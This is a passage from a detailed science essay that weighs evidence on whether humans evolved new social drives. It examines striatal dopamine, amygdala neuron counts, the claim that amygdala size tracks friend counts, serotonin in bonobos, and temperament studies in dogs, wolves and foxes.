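A failure to find changes is therefore weak evidence against them unless the method could have found them. Suppose the initial probability of a change in human social drives is 50%. If a study would detect such a change only 5% of the time and has no false positives, a negative result should lower that probability to about 49%. If the study would detect it 80% of the time, a negative result should lower the probability to about 17%. Volume measurements and ordinary scans of the hypothalamus are close to the first case. A large single-cell comparison with apes could come closer to the second, but nobody appears to have done one.

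By the same calculation, failing to find a change with a weak method makes a change only slightly less likely, but it cannot make one more likely. Anyone who argues that human drives changed in ways too small to detect therefore needs a separate reason to think so. Mouse strains differ in their response to isolation, which is a reason to think such a change could happen quickly but doesn't show that it happened in humans.

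A much better test looks feasible. Littleton and colleagues note that single-nucleus sequencing works on archived frozen tissue, and the team that made the bulk comparison had frozen hypothalamus samples from chimpanzees, bonobos, humans and macaques. If enough suitable tissue remains, researchers could sequence nuclei from the medial preoptic area of all four species. They could check whether the human counterparts of the neurons that drive parental care and the need for company in mice have human-specific receptors, or whether humans have a group of neurons there that no ape has.

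## Dopamine and acetylcholine in the human striatum

Researchers have compared the striatum in humans and apes more thoroughly than the hypothalamus. The anthropologists Mary Ann Raghanti and Owen Lovejoy, of Kent State University, think that the chemistry of the striatum changed early in the human lineage and made our ancestors more sociable before their brains grew. If they are right, social life helped to enlarge the cortex, and a larger cortex cannot have been the first thing to make human social life distinctive.

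### Where the two chemicals come from

Two main groups of midbrain cells send dopamine fibres to the striatum. The group in the substantia nigra supplies the dorsal (upper) striatum, which consists of the caudate nucleus and the putamen and helps control movement and goal-directed action. The group in the nearby ventral tegmental area supplies the ventral (lower) striatum, which is mostly the nucleus accumbens, a region important for reward and motivation. PsyPost's *Dopamine's stronghold is the striatum, not the cortex, brain imaging study suggests* describes images in which dopamine fibres are dense in the striatum and sparse in the cortex.

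According to the ACNP, an American society for research on drugs and the brain, acetylcholine in the striatum comes mostly from interneurons, cells whose fibres stay within the region. *An anatomical hotspot for striatal dopamine-acetylcholine interactions during reward and movement* reports that in one part of the mouse striatum, dopamine regularly preceded acetylcholine and suppressed it. Acetylcholine can also trigger firing in the dopamine fibres themselves, as Neuroscience News reported in 2022.

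A change in this system could therefore be in Byrnes's steering subsystem, in his learning subsystem, or in a link between them. Extra dopamine fibres might come from additional midbrain cells, which are in the steering subsystem, or from existing cells that branch more, which would strengthen a link between the subsystems. Extra dopamine might also come from cells inside the striatum, which would be a change in the learning subsystem, as would most changes in acetylcholine.

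More dopamine would not necessarily make an animal more sociable. In the textbook model of reward learning, dopamine signals the difference between the reward an animal receives, *r*, and the reward it expected, *V*. Each experience changes *V* by *αg*(*r* − *V*), where *α* is the learning rate and *g* is the strength of the dopamine signal. Suppose that *α* is 0.1, *V* starts at 0, and a friendly face and a ripe fig each give a reward of 1. After ten experiences of each, an animal with a *g* of 1 values both at 0.65. Doubling *g* raises both values to 0.89, and both eventually approach 1 at either signal strength. Faces would become worth more than figs only if *r* rose for faces, which is a change in a drive. Raghanti and Lovejoy therefore need a further reason to expect a social effect.

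### What Raghanti's group counted

Raghanti, Edler and colleagues (2018), in *A neurochemical hypothesis for the origin of hominids*, compared the striatum in humans, chimpanzees, gorillas, baboons, macaques and capuchin monkeys. They stained brain slices for the fibres that carry dopamine and acetylcholine and measured how densely those fibres filled the tissue. Vasiliev (2018), in *Neurochemical origin of man*, puts the sample at 38 individuals, about six per species.

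Only humans combined high dopamine, serotonin and neuropeptide Y (a small signalling protein that also stimulates appetite) with low acetylcholine. Parts of this profile are older than humans. Chimpanzees and gorillas also have high serotonin, according to Scientific American's *Cocktail of Brain Chemicals May Be a Key to What Makes Us*, and chimpanzees, but not gorillas, also have high neuropeptide Y in the dorsal striatum. That leaves higher dopamine and lower acetylcholine as the candidates for a human-specific change.

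The evidence is better for dopamine. Raghanti, Edler and colleagues (2016), in *Human-specific increase of dopaminergic innervation in a striatal region associated with speech*, measured dopamine fibres in five regions of the basal ganglia and found a human increase in only one, the medial caudate nucleus. To look for an effect of experience, they compared chimpanzees that had learned from others to make attention-getting sounds with chimpanzees that did not make them, and found no difference in dopamine fibres. This kind of learning is therefore unlikely to have caused the human increase, though a human upbringing differs from a chimpanzee's in many other ways.

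The acetylcholine result is less certain. *Cholinergic innervation of the basal ganglia in humans and other anthropoid primates* (Stephenson, Edler and colleagues, 2017) found no difference between species in the medial caudate, where humans have more dopamine. Species did differ in other regions, but the differences did not follow the primate family tree, so it is hard to tell whether acetylcholine fell in humans or rose in some apes. *Comparative analysis of the cellular landscape in mammalian striatum* (2026), which sorted single cells from several mammals including chimpanzees, reports only a downward trend in the human interneurons that make acetylcholine.

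In *The nucleus accumbens and ventral pallidum exhibit greater dopaminergic innervation in humans*, Hirter, Miller and colleagues (2021) extended the comparison to these two parts of the reward system. The ventral pallidum receives signals from the ventral striatum and helps encode a reward's value. They compared 50 brains, including six from humans, five from chimpanzees and five from bonobos, a species the 2018 sample had lacked. Humans had more dopamine fibre per neuron in the accumbens than any other species did, and more in the pallidum than other primates did.

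### Why fibre per neuron can mislead

Hirter's team measured the fibres by placing imaginary hemispheres a few micrometres across in the magnified tissue and counting the stained fibres that crossed their surfaces. The number of crossings gives the length of fibre in a given volume. The team divided this length by the number of neurons in the same volume, because neurons are more thinly spread in larger brains. The resulting length of fibre per neuron rises with more fibre, but also with fewer neurons.

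Raghanti, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *Hedonic eating, obesity, and addiction result from increased neuropeptide Y*, used the same ratio for neuropeptide Y in the accumbens, and their figures show how much it matters. They found more fibre per neuron in humans than in the 12 other primates they examined. Multiplying each species' average ratio by its average neuron density gives a rough value for fibre per unit of volume:

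| Species | Neurons per mm³ | Fibre per neuron (human = 100) | Fibre per volume (human = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 31,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Chimpanzee | 46,000 | 46 | 67 |
| Bonobo | 100,000 | 24 | 76 |
| Gorilla | 55,000 | 27 | 48 |
| Capuchin | 62,000 | 52 | 103 |
| Tamarin | 93,000 | 38 | 115 |

When measured by volume, humans still exceed the apes, but the gap with chimpanzees shrinks from 2.2-fold to about 1.5-fold, and humans no longer exceed tamarins or capuchins. The dopamine ratio in the accumbens has the same weakness. If human neurons there are about two-thirds as dense as a chimpanzee's, humans would have about 1.5 times as much dopamine fibre per neuron without any extra fibre.

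Fibre per neuron may still be the better measure if each neuron responds mainly to the fibres that contact it, but fibre per volume may be better if the chemical those fibres release spreads through the tissue, as dopamine partly does. Raghanti's team also found that neuropeptide Y fibre per neuron rises with brain size across primates. Humans were above that trend, but the difference was only just significant (*p* = 0.05).

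The studies are not fully independent either. Five of the six people in Hirter's sample match people in the 2023 sample by age and sex, so they are probably the same individuals. Raghanti is an author of every study of stained striatal fibres described here. A study of different brains by a second laboratory would add more than a study of another region in the same collection.

### Interneurons that can make dopamine

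Evidence from gene activity also points to a change in dopamine, though partly in different cells. *Molecular and cellular reorganization of neural circuits in the human lineage* (Sousa, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) examined 16 brain regions from six humans, five chimpanzees and five macaques, and found that the striatum had the most genes with human-specific activity. The 2020 transcriptome map of 33 regions found no particular excess of human changes in the striatum, but it compared human changes with ape changes, and the striatum may have changed a great deal in both lineages.

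Two of the genes that were more active in the human striatum encode the enzymes that turn the amino acid tyrosine into dopamine. The first, tyrosine hydroxylase (TH), is also the enzyme Raghanti's group stains to find dopamine fibres. Sousa's team counted interneurons containing TH in 45 brains from nine primate species and found more in humans than in any other species, in both the caudate and the putamen.

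These interneurons are rare. Sousa and colleagues grew similar cells from human stem cells and found dopamine in the surrounding fluid, so the cells can release it in a dish. In an adult striatum, they may release very little compared with the midbrain fibres. If their dopamine does matter, the change would be in the learning subsystem.

Humans, orangutans and monkeys have TH interneurons in the cortex, but chimpanzees, bonobos and gorillas do not. A comparison with chimpanzees alone could therefore make these cells look like a human gain. Sousa and colleagues think that the common ancestor of humans and the African apes most likely lost the cells, or stopped making TH in them, and that the human lineage later regained them. Macaques would presumably share any social effect of having these cells.

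In the striatum, the human increase probably involves an evolutionarily old kind of cell. The 2026 comparison found a group of TH interneurons mainly in mice, where they made up 16% of striatal interneurons, and a related group, named after the gene TAC3, in primates. Earlier researchers had thought the TAC3 group was found mainly in primates, but *Comparative analysis of the cellular landscape in mammalian striatum* reports both groups in bats. *Interneuron diversity in the human dorsal striatum* (Garma, Harder and colleagues, 2023) also reports that human TAC3 cells share important features with mouse TH cells.

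The 2026 comparison found no differences in the abundance of cell types among primates. That need not contradict Sousa's count, because sorting cells by the activity of many genes may split neurons that contain TH among several groups. In people, the TH gene may be active in more cells of an existing type.

### The proposed chain of events

Raghanti and Lovejoy think this new chemical balance made early human ancestors more responsive to one another and less aggressive. In their account, males then began to bring food to particular females and form lasting pairs, and more females and young survived. The most socially sensitive individuals benefited most from cooperation, learning from others and eventually language, which favoured larger brains.

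| Step | Evidence offered | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Humans have more striatal dopamine and less acetylcholine | Fibres in stained tissue from living species | Fibre density measured; amounts released inferred |
| The balance increases sensitivity to social cues and reduces aggression | Animal experiments and studies of people | Inferred; not tested by comparing species |
| Early males provided food and formed pairs | Small canine teeth and upright walking in fossils | Conjectured |
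| Females and young survived better | Population studies of macaques | Conjectured |
| Selection enlarged the brain and produced language | Brains grew after canines shrank | Order partly known; cause conjectured |

Neurotransmitter release depends on how often axons fire as well as how many there are, so Raghanti's statement to UPI (2018) that "the more axons you have, the more neurotransmitters you have" is only a reasonable first guess. If acetylcholine triggers some dopamine release, lower acetylcholine could reduce that release. Sousa and colleagues also found that the genes for three dopamine receptors were less active in the human striatum than in the chimpanzee's or macaque's. Fewer receptors might partly cancel the effect of more dopamine, although gene activity is only an indirect measure of receptor numbers.

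The argument for a social effect depends on a theory about the two parts of the striatum. According to Hirter and colleagues, high acetylcholine favours the dorsal part and behaviour driven by an animal's own goals, while high dopamine favours the ventral part and behaviour that responds to outside events, including what others do. A person whose behaviour depends more on outside events might notice disapproval sooner and conform more readily.

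But the theory explains greater responsiveness in general better than greater concern for other people, because a rustle in the grass and the smell of food are outside events too. Hirter's team cites research that links the accumbens to conformity, compassion and altruism, but much of it used brain scans that measure activity, not dopamine. Even where dopamine is responsible, it may be responding to a value that another circuit has already given to approval.

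### Other explanations for the same chemistry

Members of the same group have proposed several functions for the changes. In 2016, they linked the extra dopamine in the medial caudate to speech and flexible behaviour. In 2018, they emphasised empathy and conformity. By 2023, they were suggesting that dopamine and neuropeptide Y together made humans prone to addiction and overeating.

The case for appetite is at least as direct as the social one. Injecting neuropeptide Y into the nucleus accumbens makes rats prefer fat, and a taste for fat could have helped early humans feed a growing brain. Raghanti and colleagues argue that the two effects are compatible. They cite an experiment in which neuropeptide Y made mice more sociable, though they add that it may have done so by reducing anxiety. One chemical can have several effects, but allowing for this makes it hard to say what observation would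 count against a social function.

Their 2023 data also do not show which subsystem changed. Neuropeptide Y fibres in the accumbens come partly from local interneurons and partly from the arcuate nucleus of the hypothalamus. The share of accumbens neurons that make neuropeptide Y did not differ between species, so a larger share of local cells probably does not explain the additional fibres. The local cells may branch more, or the hypothalamus may send more fibres. More fibres from the hypothalamus would mean a stronger link from a steering circuit to a learning circuit, though perhaps one concerned with food.

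Other researchers attribute the dopamine changes to non-social causes. *Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities Than Brain* describes Fred Previc's hypothesis that endurance hunting in the heat led to higher dopamine. Sousa's team emphasised working memory, reasoning and exploration. *Morphological and anatomical variations in subcortical anatomy between humans and chimpanzees* (2026) reports that the parts of the striatum that expanded in humans are associated with language and fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems). These associations are more consistent with a better learning system than with a new social drive.

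Some of the difference might also lie in the striatum's connections with the cortex. *Functional parcellation of human and macaque striatum reveals human-specific connectivity* reports connections in the dorsal caudate found in people but not in macaques, but the comparison included no apes.

### Monogamy, bonobos and fossils

Hirter's team expected the monogamous species in its sample (humans, marmosets, tamarins and owl monkeys) to have more dopamine fibres in the ventral pallidum than the others. Instead, it mainly found that humans had more than other primates. Humans also had more in the accumbens than all the monogamous monkeys. An increase found only in humans cannot show that dopamine is associated with monogamy, because humans differ from monkeys in many other ways.

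Even a firm link with monogamy would not explain tolerance of strangers. Hirter and colleagues cite studies linking pair-bonding to dopamine in some rodents and to activity in reward areas in titi monkeys, but note that monogamy in these animals includes aggression towards unfamiliar members of their own species.

Bonobos offer a better test of the link with tolerance. If neuropeptide Y in the accumbens makes primates friendlier, bonobos should have more of it than chimpanzees. In the 2023 data, bonobos had about half as much fibre per neuron as chimpanzees, but the difference was not significant and the sample included only four bonobos. The pattern might be different for dopamine. Raghanti and Lovejoy planned a more direct test using brains from apes with lifelong behavioural records. They predicted higher dopamine in the more monogamous primates and higher acetylcholine in the more aggressive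 ones.

The survival step depends on a companion study of macaques, the most successful primates after humans. Richard Meindl, Lovejoy and their colleagues found that macaque populations grow well because female survival is unusually high. Raghanti and Lovejoy suggest that monogamy raised survival in the same way among early human females. But macaques are not monogamous and do not have the human striatal profile, so neither is necessary for high female survival.

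For the timing, the hypothesis relies on *Ardipithecus ramidus*, which lived about 4.4 million years ago, probably near the start of the human lineage. Kent State University's *Dramatic Change in Brain Chemistry May Have Initiated Human Evolution* points out that its males had much smaller canines than male apes, which use these teeth to threaten rivals. The species also shows early signs of walking upright, which would have helped males carry food. Its brain was about the size of a chimpanzee's.

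Small canines suggest less fighting, and Raghanti and colleagues note that among living non-human primates, only monogamous species have males and females with canines of similar size. In gibbons, however, the canines are similar because females also have large ones, so gibbons are a poor guide to an ancestor in which both sexes had small canines. Canines might also have shrunk because of a change in diet. Staes (2018) notes that researchers still debate whether the common ancestor was more like a chimpanzee or a bonobo, so it may not have been very aggressive to begin with.

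The anthropologist Clifford Jolly, who was not involved in the 2018 research, told Scientific American that the link between this chemistry and temperament "remains a hypothesis, although a strongly-founded one". The measurements support a human change in striatal dopamine, but they come only from living species, so they cannot show when it happened. The fossils suggest that behaviour began to change before the brain grew, which counts against the idea that a larger cortex had to come first. But a change in the hypothalamus that made males less aggressive could have produced the same teeth, so the fossils are not specific evidence for a change in the striatum.

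## The human amygdala and the size of social networks

Like the striatum, the amygdala belongs to Byrnes's learning subsystem, but it also sends signals directly to the hypothalamus and brainstem. A change in the human amygdala could therefore have affected what people learn about one another or how strongly they react to one another. Which is more likely depends on which part of the amygdala changed.

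### Four nuclei and their connections

The primate amygdala contains at least 13 nuclei, which are distinct clusters of neurons, but comparisons between species usually cover only four. The lateral nucleus receives most of the signals from the cortex, especially from areas of the temporal lobe that combine information from several senses. The basal nucleus sends signals back to the cortex. The accessory basal nucleus combines signals from the lateral nucleus with signals from the hypothalamus about the state of the body. The central nucleus has few connections with the cortex. It receives signals from the other three nuclei and sends its own to the hypothalamus and brainstem.

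When a man hears his employer's voice sharpen, his temporal cortex identifies the speaker and sends the result to the lateral nucleus. If that tone has come before trouble, the central nucleus can make his heart beat faster.

The lateral, basal and accessory basal nuclei form the basolateral complex. It makes up 28% of the amygdala's volume in rats, 62% in macaques and 69% in humans, according to *Multispecies characterization of immature neurons in the mammalian amygdala reveals their expansion*. Humans therefore share most of their difference from rats with macaques.

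### Neuron counts in humans and apes

Katerina Semendeferi and her colleagues in San Diego have made the main comparisons with apes. In *A comparative volumetric analysis of the amygdaloid complex and basolateral division*, Barger, Stefanacci and Semendeferi (2007) found that the human lateral nucleus was larger than they expected for an ape with a human-sized brain. A nucleus can grow without gaining neurons, so the group then counted the neurons.

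Barger, Stefanacci and colleagues (2012), in *Neuronal Populations in the Basolateral Nuclei of the Amygdala Are Differentially Increased*, examined one amygdala from each of 35 brains: 11 from humans, 21 from apes (chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas, orangutans and gibbons) and three from long-tailed macaques. They cut the tissue into thin sections, counted the neurons inside small boxes spaced evenly through each nucleus, and divided the count by the fraction of the nucleus sampled to estimate the total. For example, if the boxes sample 1/20,000 of a nucleus and contain 200 neurons, the nucleus has about four million. The method needs no assumptions about the size or shape of the cells.

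Barger, Hanson and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence for evolutionary specialization in human limbic structures*, later compared the volumes of the same nuclei in 17 apes and one human. The table gives the average neuron numbers from the 2012 count, in millions. The last column shows the volume of each nucleus in the human brain divided by its average volume in five chimpanzees.

| Nucleus | Human | Bonobo | Chimpanzee | Human volume ÷ chimpanzee volume |
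|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lateral | 4.32 | 3.22 | 2.87 | 4.3 |
| Basal | 3.59 | 3.82 | 4.10 | 2.3 |
| Accessory basal | 1.36 | 1.20 | 1.28 | 3.0 |
| Central | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.8 |
| Whole amygdala | 13.27 | 12.28 | 12.05 | 3.4 |

The human brain is three times the size of a chimpanzee's, but its amygdala has hardly more neurons. Those neurons are distributed differently, however. Of the four nuclei compared, the lateral nucleus has the most neurons in humans, while the basal nucleus has the most in every other ape.

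The human lateral nucleus has 4.3 million neurons, 59% more than the roughly 2.7 million predicted from the allometric trend in other primates. Barger's team based this prediction on the number of neurons in the rest of the amygdala, so the 59% means that the lateral nucleus gained neurons relative to the rest of the amygdala. Because the prediction did not use brain size, the result does not show that humans have unusually many amygdala neurons for their brain size.

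The change probably happened on the human line. The lateral nucleus holds 32.5% of amygdala neurons in humans and between 22% and 26% in all apes, including gibbons, whose ancestors separated from ours long before chimpanzees' did. Long-tailed macaques are in between, at 27%. Barger and colleagues note that in rhesus macaques, as in apes, the basal nucleus has more neurons than the lateral. The balance between the two nuclei can evidently shift among close relatives, so the human shift may not have required many genetic changes.

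The 2014 percentages look quite different from the 2012 ones mostly because of how they were calculated. Barger and colleagues reported that the human lateral nucleus was 37% larger than predicted from the size of the cerebral hemisphere, and the central nucleus 312% smaller. A volume can't be 312% smaller than another in the ordinary sense, but the team divided each difference by the human value instead of the predicted one. Dividing by the predicted value puts the lateral nucleus about 59% above the prediction and the central nucleus about 76% below it.

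The volumes are less certain than the counts because they depend on one person's brain. García-Amado and Prensa (2012), in *Stereological Analysis of Neuron, Glial and Endothelial Cell Numbers*, examined seven other human brains and found 15.3 million neurons in the amygdala, fairly close to Barger's figure. But the amygdala's average volume in those brains was 0.96 cubic centimetres, compared with 2.03 in Barger's. Tissue shrinks by different amounts in different laboratories, which may explain much of the difference. With the smaller figure, the human amygdala would be only 1.6 times as large as a chimpanzee's.

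Counts from different laboratories also need to be compared with care. *Stereological study of the neuronal number and volume of 38 brain subdivisions* gives two averages for the lateral nucleus in people without autism, 4.0 million and 5.5 million neurons. That difference is slightly larger than the one between humans and chimpanzees in the table. In the 2012 study, Cynthia Schumann had counted the neurons in ten of the 11 human brains and Nicole Barger counted those in the apes, but their results agreed to within 5% on two brains they both counted. A more serious weakness is that all the humans were male and all the chimpanzees female.

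### Growth alongside the cortex or a new drive

Barger and colleagues suggest that the lateral nucleus gained neurons because it had more cortical signals to process. They cite a finding that the temporal cortex, the nucleus's main source of input, is 23% larger in humans than expected for a primate. Across primates, the basolateral complex and nearby cortical nuclei tend to be larger in species with a larger neocortex, but the central nucleus and its neighbours do not follow this pattern.

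This explanation seems more likely than a new drive. If humans had evolved an innate liking for approval, its circuit would be in the hypothalamus or brainstem, and any trace of it in the amygdala should be in the nuclei that exchange signals with those regions. The central nucleus is one of these, and it has no more neurons in humans than in chimpanzees. The nucleus that did gain neurons receives what the cortex has learned. The extra neurons might let a person attach fear or trust to finer distinctions, such as the difference between one colleague's joking insult and another's serious one.

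Nobody has tested the explanation directly, though. A direct test would use the size of the temporal cortex in many primates to predict the number of neurons in the lateral nucleus, then check whether humans fit the trend. If humans had far more neurons than predicted, growth alongside the cortex would not be enough to explain the number. Two other findings would also count against the explanation: that the additional neurons belong to a type other apes lack, or that they respond to faces and voices before a baby has learned anything about them.

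The human amygdala may contain new cell populations. *Molecular and cellular evolution of the amygdala across species* compared single cells from humans, macaques, mice and chickens. The central nucleus was among the least changed parts, but in humans it was enriched in inhibitory neurons with an active gene for a dopamine receptor. The human basolateral complex was enriched in one type of excitatory neuron. The comparison included no apes other than humans, so all great apes could share these traits.

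Barger's counts also leave gaps, because the four nuclei contain only 73% of the neurons in the human amygdala. The remainder includes the medial nucleus, which is closely linked to the hypothalamus and would be a natural place to look for a changed drive. Researchers could easily miss a small group of new cells there, as they could in the hypothalamus.

### Amygdala volume and the number of friends

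A separate claim is that people with a larger amygdala have more friends. Researchers usually trace it to a 2011 paper by Kevin Bickart and his colleagues, who scanned 58 healthy adults aged 19 to 83 and asked how many people they were regularly in touch with. After allowing for age and head size, a person whose left amygdala was one standard deviation larger than average had a network about 0.38 standard deviations larger, compared with 0.29 for the right amygdala. If the first figure is treated as a simple correlation, left amygdala volume accounts for about 14% of the variation in network size. Network size was not related to the volume of the hippocampus, and amygdala volume did not predict how satisfied people were with their lives.

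*Online social network size is reflected in human brain structure* reported a similar relation for Facebook friends. The team first found it in 125 people and then tested it in another 40. In the second group, the number of friends correlated with grey matter density in the left (0.33) and right (0.48) amygdala. McGugin, Roche and colleagues (2024) argue in *Challenges in replication* that this study is not a replication of Bickart's result, although later writers often cite it as one. Grey matter density is a different measurement from volume, and a person can have hundreds of Facebook friends but very few regular contacts.

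Other attempts to find the relation have failed. Discover's *Failed Replications* describes a study of 36 students that retested 17 published links between brain structure and behaviour, including the one with Facebook friends. *No strong evidence that social network index is associated with gray matter* reports a larger, preregistered test in 92 healthy adults. The researchers used the same kind of questionnaire as Bickart's team and found no significant relation between network size and the volume of any brain region.

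These failures are weaker evidence than they may seem. If the true correlation is 0.3, a study needs about 85 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it, so 36 students were too few. The 92 adults would have been enough for a single test of the amygdala, but the team examined many regions and had to set a stricter threshold for each. If the true correlation is only 0.1, a single test needs about 780 people, far more than any of the studies that counted contacts or friends had.

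Researchers have mostly used larger datasets to study other aspects of social life. Kiesow and colleagues (2020) related the volumes of the amygdala and connected regions to loneliness, household size and social support, with different results for men and women. *Population variability in social brain morphology for social support, household size* linked amygdala volume to how often people received support and, in women, to satisfaction with their friendships, whereas Bickart's team had found no relation with perceived support. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have tested the original claim in a thousand or more people. A small positive correlation seems plausible, but it is probably weaker than the one Bickart reported, because small studies that reach significance tend to overstate the effect.

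Even a firm correlation between amygdala size and social network size among people would be weak evidence about how humans came to differ from chimpanzees. Childhood diet explains part of the variation in people's height, but it does not explain why humans are taller than chimpanzees. Similarly, a person with a small amygdala and few friends still talks, teaches and follows norms, which no chimpanzee does to the same extent.

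Causation may also run the other way, with more company enlarging the amygdala. Amygdala volume correlates with group size in macaques too, and captive macaques do not choose their groups. If living among more animals makes the amygdala grow, the correlation reflects experience rather than an inherited ability to make friends.

Variation among people and variation between species may involve different parts of the amygdala. Among 60 homeless or precariously housed adults in Vancouver, those with a larger central nucleus had larger social networks, but the basolateral complex as a whole showed no such relation. The central nucleus is the one that did not grow during human evolution. Species with more neurons in the amygdala are also not always more social. Orangutans are the most solitary great apes, but they have an average of 14 million neurons in the amygdala, slightly more than humans.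 Their basal nucleus has fewer neurons than expected, which Barger and colleagues tentatively connect with their solitary lives, but the team studied only four orangutans.

### Damage and developmental disorders

The effects of damaging the amygdala are better evidence of what it contributes. *Neurobiological Bases of Social Networks* recounts that high-ranking monkeys lost their rank and became extremely submissive after surgeons removed their amygdalae.

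Very few people lose both amygdalae without wider damage. The best-studied is an American woman known as S.M., whose amygdalae were destroyed by a rare genetic disease. She has difficulty recognising fear in faces, and she is comfortable with strangers standing much closer than most people would allow. But she is outgoing, speaks normally and has raised children. She and two other patients with similar damage also panicked when they breathed air high in carbon dioxide, so other circuits, probably in the brainstem, can produce intense fear without the amygdala.

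These cases fit the idea that the amygdala helps people learn whom and what to fear, while the fear itself and the wish for company come from elsewhere. They also suggest that most of what is new in human social life does not depend on a working amygdala in adulthood. However, the disease usually damages the amygdala gradually, so S.M. may have learned much about people before she lost hers.

Williams syndrome, which results from a missing stretch of chromosome 7, makes people unusually friendly towards strangers. Autism often has nearly the opposite effect on social behaviour. According to *Serotonergic innervation of the amygdala is increased in autism spectrum disorder*, the two conditions affect similar parts of the social brain in opposite directions. One count of nine brains found 13% fewer neurons in the lateral nucleus of the amygdala in autism than in typical brains. If Williams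 syndrome has the opposite effect, it would increase the number of lateral neurons. This idea is appealing because humans also have more lateral neurons than apes.

The evidence is thin. A later count of 14 people with autism found 17% fewer neurons in the lateral nucleus, but the difference was not significant after the researchers controlled for other factors. An earlier report, cited by Barger's team, suggested that the lateral nucleus is smaller in Williams syndrome. But the syndrome affects much more than the amygdala, so a difference in the lateral nucleus could accompany the friendliness without causing it. People with the syndrome already have a human amygdala, and their extra friendliness towards strangers often puts them at risk, so it is a poor model for the selective trust that lets most people cooperate with those they don't know.

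### Serotonin in bonobos, chimpanzees and humans

The signals the amygdala receives from the brainstem might also have changed. Cells in the brainstem send fibres to the amygdala that release serotonin, a neuromodulator that seems mainly to inhibit the amygdala's output neurons. More serotonin fibres could therefore make an animal slower to respond with fear or aggression. This would change a link between the steering and learning subsystems, as in the third hypothesis.

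Stimpson, Barger and colleagues (2016), in *Differential serotonergic innervation of the amygdala in bonobos and chimpanzees*, stained serotonergic fibres in the amygdalae of six bonobos and seven chimpanzees. The bonobos, the more tolerant species, had more than twice the density of fibres. Consistent with this, Barger and colleagues had already found that bonobos had about 30% fewer neurons than chimpanzees in the amygdala's central nucleus, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

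Lew, Hanson and colleagues (2019), in *Serotonergic innervation of the human amygdala and evolutionary implications*, then measured six human amygdalae with the same kind of stain. Fibre density was highest in the central nucleus, at about 6.6 metres per cubic millimetre, and lowest in the lateral nucleus, at 3.7. Humans had significantly denser fibres than chimpanzees in every nucleus except the lateral. Humans and bonobos did not differ significantly in any nucleus, though the human average in the accessory basal nucleus was about twice the bonobo average.

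Fibre density has the same weakness here as in the striatum, but here it may hide a human increase. If Barger's volumes are right, neurons in the lateral nucleus have nearly three times as much space around them in humans as in chimpanzees, so equal fibre density would mean nearly three times as much fibre per neuron in humans. In the central nucleus, neurons are about equally spaced in the two species, so humans have more fibre there both per unit volume and per neuron.

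The comparison between humans and apes is rough. Different laboratories prepared the tissue, which may have shrunk by different amounts. The only woman among the six humans had the densest fibres in all four nuclei, and she had died of sepsis, which can disturb the brain's chemistry. Two of the six humans showed hardly any difference between nuclei.

It is also unclear whether humans and bonobos kept dense serotonin fibres that chimpanzees lost, or each gained them separately. Lew and colleagues found no measurement in monkeys that could settle this. In macaques, the central nucleus also has the densest serotonin fibres, so that part of the human pattern may be old.

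Two other comparisons count against a simple rule that more serotonin fibres make an animal more tolerant. In *A comparison of cell density and serotonergic innervation of the amygdala*, Jones, Erwin and colleagues examined four macaque species with different temperaments, and the fibres did not follow the predicted pattern. People with Williams syndrome tend to have fewer serotonin fibres in the amygdala than typical people, and people with autism tend to have slightly more. These differences fell just short of significance even in the nuclei where they were clearest (*p* = 0.051), but they run in the opposite direction to what the bonobo result would suggest.

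## Temperament as the source of human cooperation

The denser serotonin fibres in the bonobo amygdala fit a broader proposal that human cooperation began with a change in temperament. The anthropologist Brian Hare and the psychologist Michael Tomasello proposed this in *Human-like social skills in dogs?* (2005) and called it the emotional reactivity hypothesis. Emotional reactivity is how readily and strongly an animal responds to others with fear or aggression.

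An animal that flees from others or attacks them cannot use what it knows to work with them. If selection makes it calmer, it can apply abilities it already has to new problems, and selection can then act on those abilities too. For example, being good at guessing what a partner will do brings little advantage in a group whose members are too wary to eat side by side, but it brings more food once they work together. Hare and Tomasello (2005) suggest that something similar happened in human ancestors, because humans and chimpanzees also differ in temperament.

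The rival view is that new social cognition came first and made cooperation worthwhile. Hare had earlier held this view about dogs. *Best Friend Bests Chimp* (Harvard Magazine, 2003) reports that he and his team concluded in 2002 that domestication had selected dogs for their ability to communicate with people, though he already planned to test in Siberia whether the ability was a by-product. The two views differ on which part of the brain changed first. A calmer temperament could come from altered drives or from altered signals between the steering and learning subsystems, whereas a new way of understanding others would be a change in the learning subsystem.

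### Dogs, wolves and pointing

In the standard test, an experimenter hides food in one of two containers and points to the correct one. Dogs usually follow the point, even as puppies, and controls show that they are not just smelling the food. Hare (2017), in *Survival of the Friendliest*, reports that chimpanzees can slowly learn to use such a gesture but have great difficulty applying what they learn to a new gesture. Wolves also do poorly, unless people handle them intensively when they are very young.

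Pet dogs live with people and most wolves do not, so upbringing might explain the difference. Hannah Salomons, Hare and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Cooperative communication with humans evolved to emerge early in domestic dogs*, with 44 dog puppies and 37 wolf puppies. People had raised the wolf puppies by hand, in almost constant contact with them, while most of the dog puppies had stayed with their mothers and littermates. In the pointing test, 17 of 31 dog puppies chose correctly more often than chance, but none of 26 wolf puppies did. The two groups did about equally well on tests of memory and self-control.

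Upbringing therefore cannot explain the difference, but temperament might. The dog puppies were also about 30 times as likely as the wolves to approach a stranger. They may have followed the pointing gesture because they were at ease with people or because they understood it better, and both views of dog evolution predict this result.

The dog behaviour researchers Ádám Miklósi and József Topál argued in 2005 that a calm temperament is not enough to explain dogs' social skills. In their group's observations of 160 dogs, those that reacted aggressively to a threatening person followed pointing as well as friendly ones did. Wolves with long experience of people followed pointing almost as well as dogs, but were less inclined to start communicating with a person. In their reply, *The emotional reactivity hypothesis and cognitive evolution*, Hare and Tomasello conceded that there was little direct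 evidence that lower reactivity had produced dogs' social skills.

Evidence from other species is also mixed. *Self domestication and the evolution of language* reports that some undomesticated dolphins and seals seem to understand human signals, while tests of cats, horses and goats have been inconclusive. The successful dolphins and seals had usually worked closely with people for years. Domestication is therefore not necessary for understanding human signals, and may not be sufficient.

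### The Siberian foxes

A breeding experiment can separate temperament from skill. In 1959, researchers in Novosibirsk began breeding silver foxes for tameness, starting with 30 males and 100 females from fur farms. According to *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes*, they let only about 5% of males and 20% of females breed in each generation. They never selected foxes for their ability to understand gestures.

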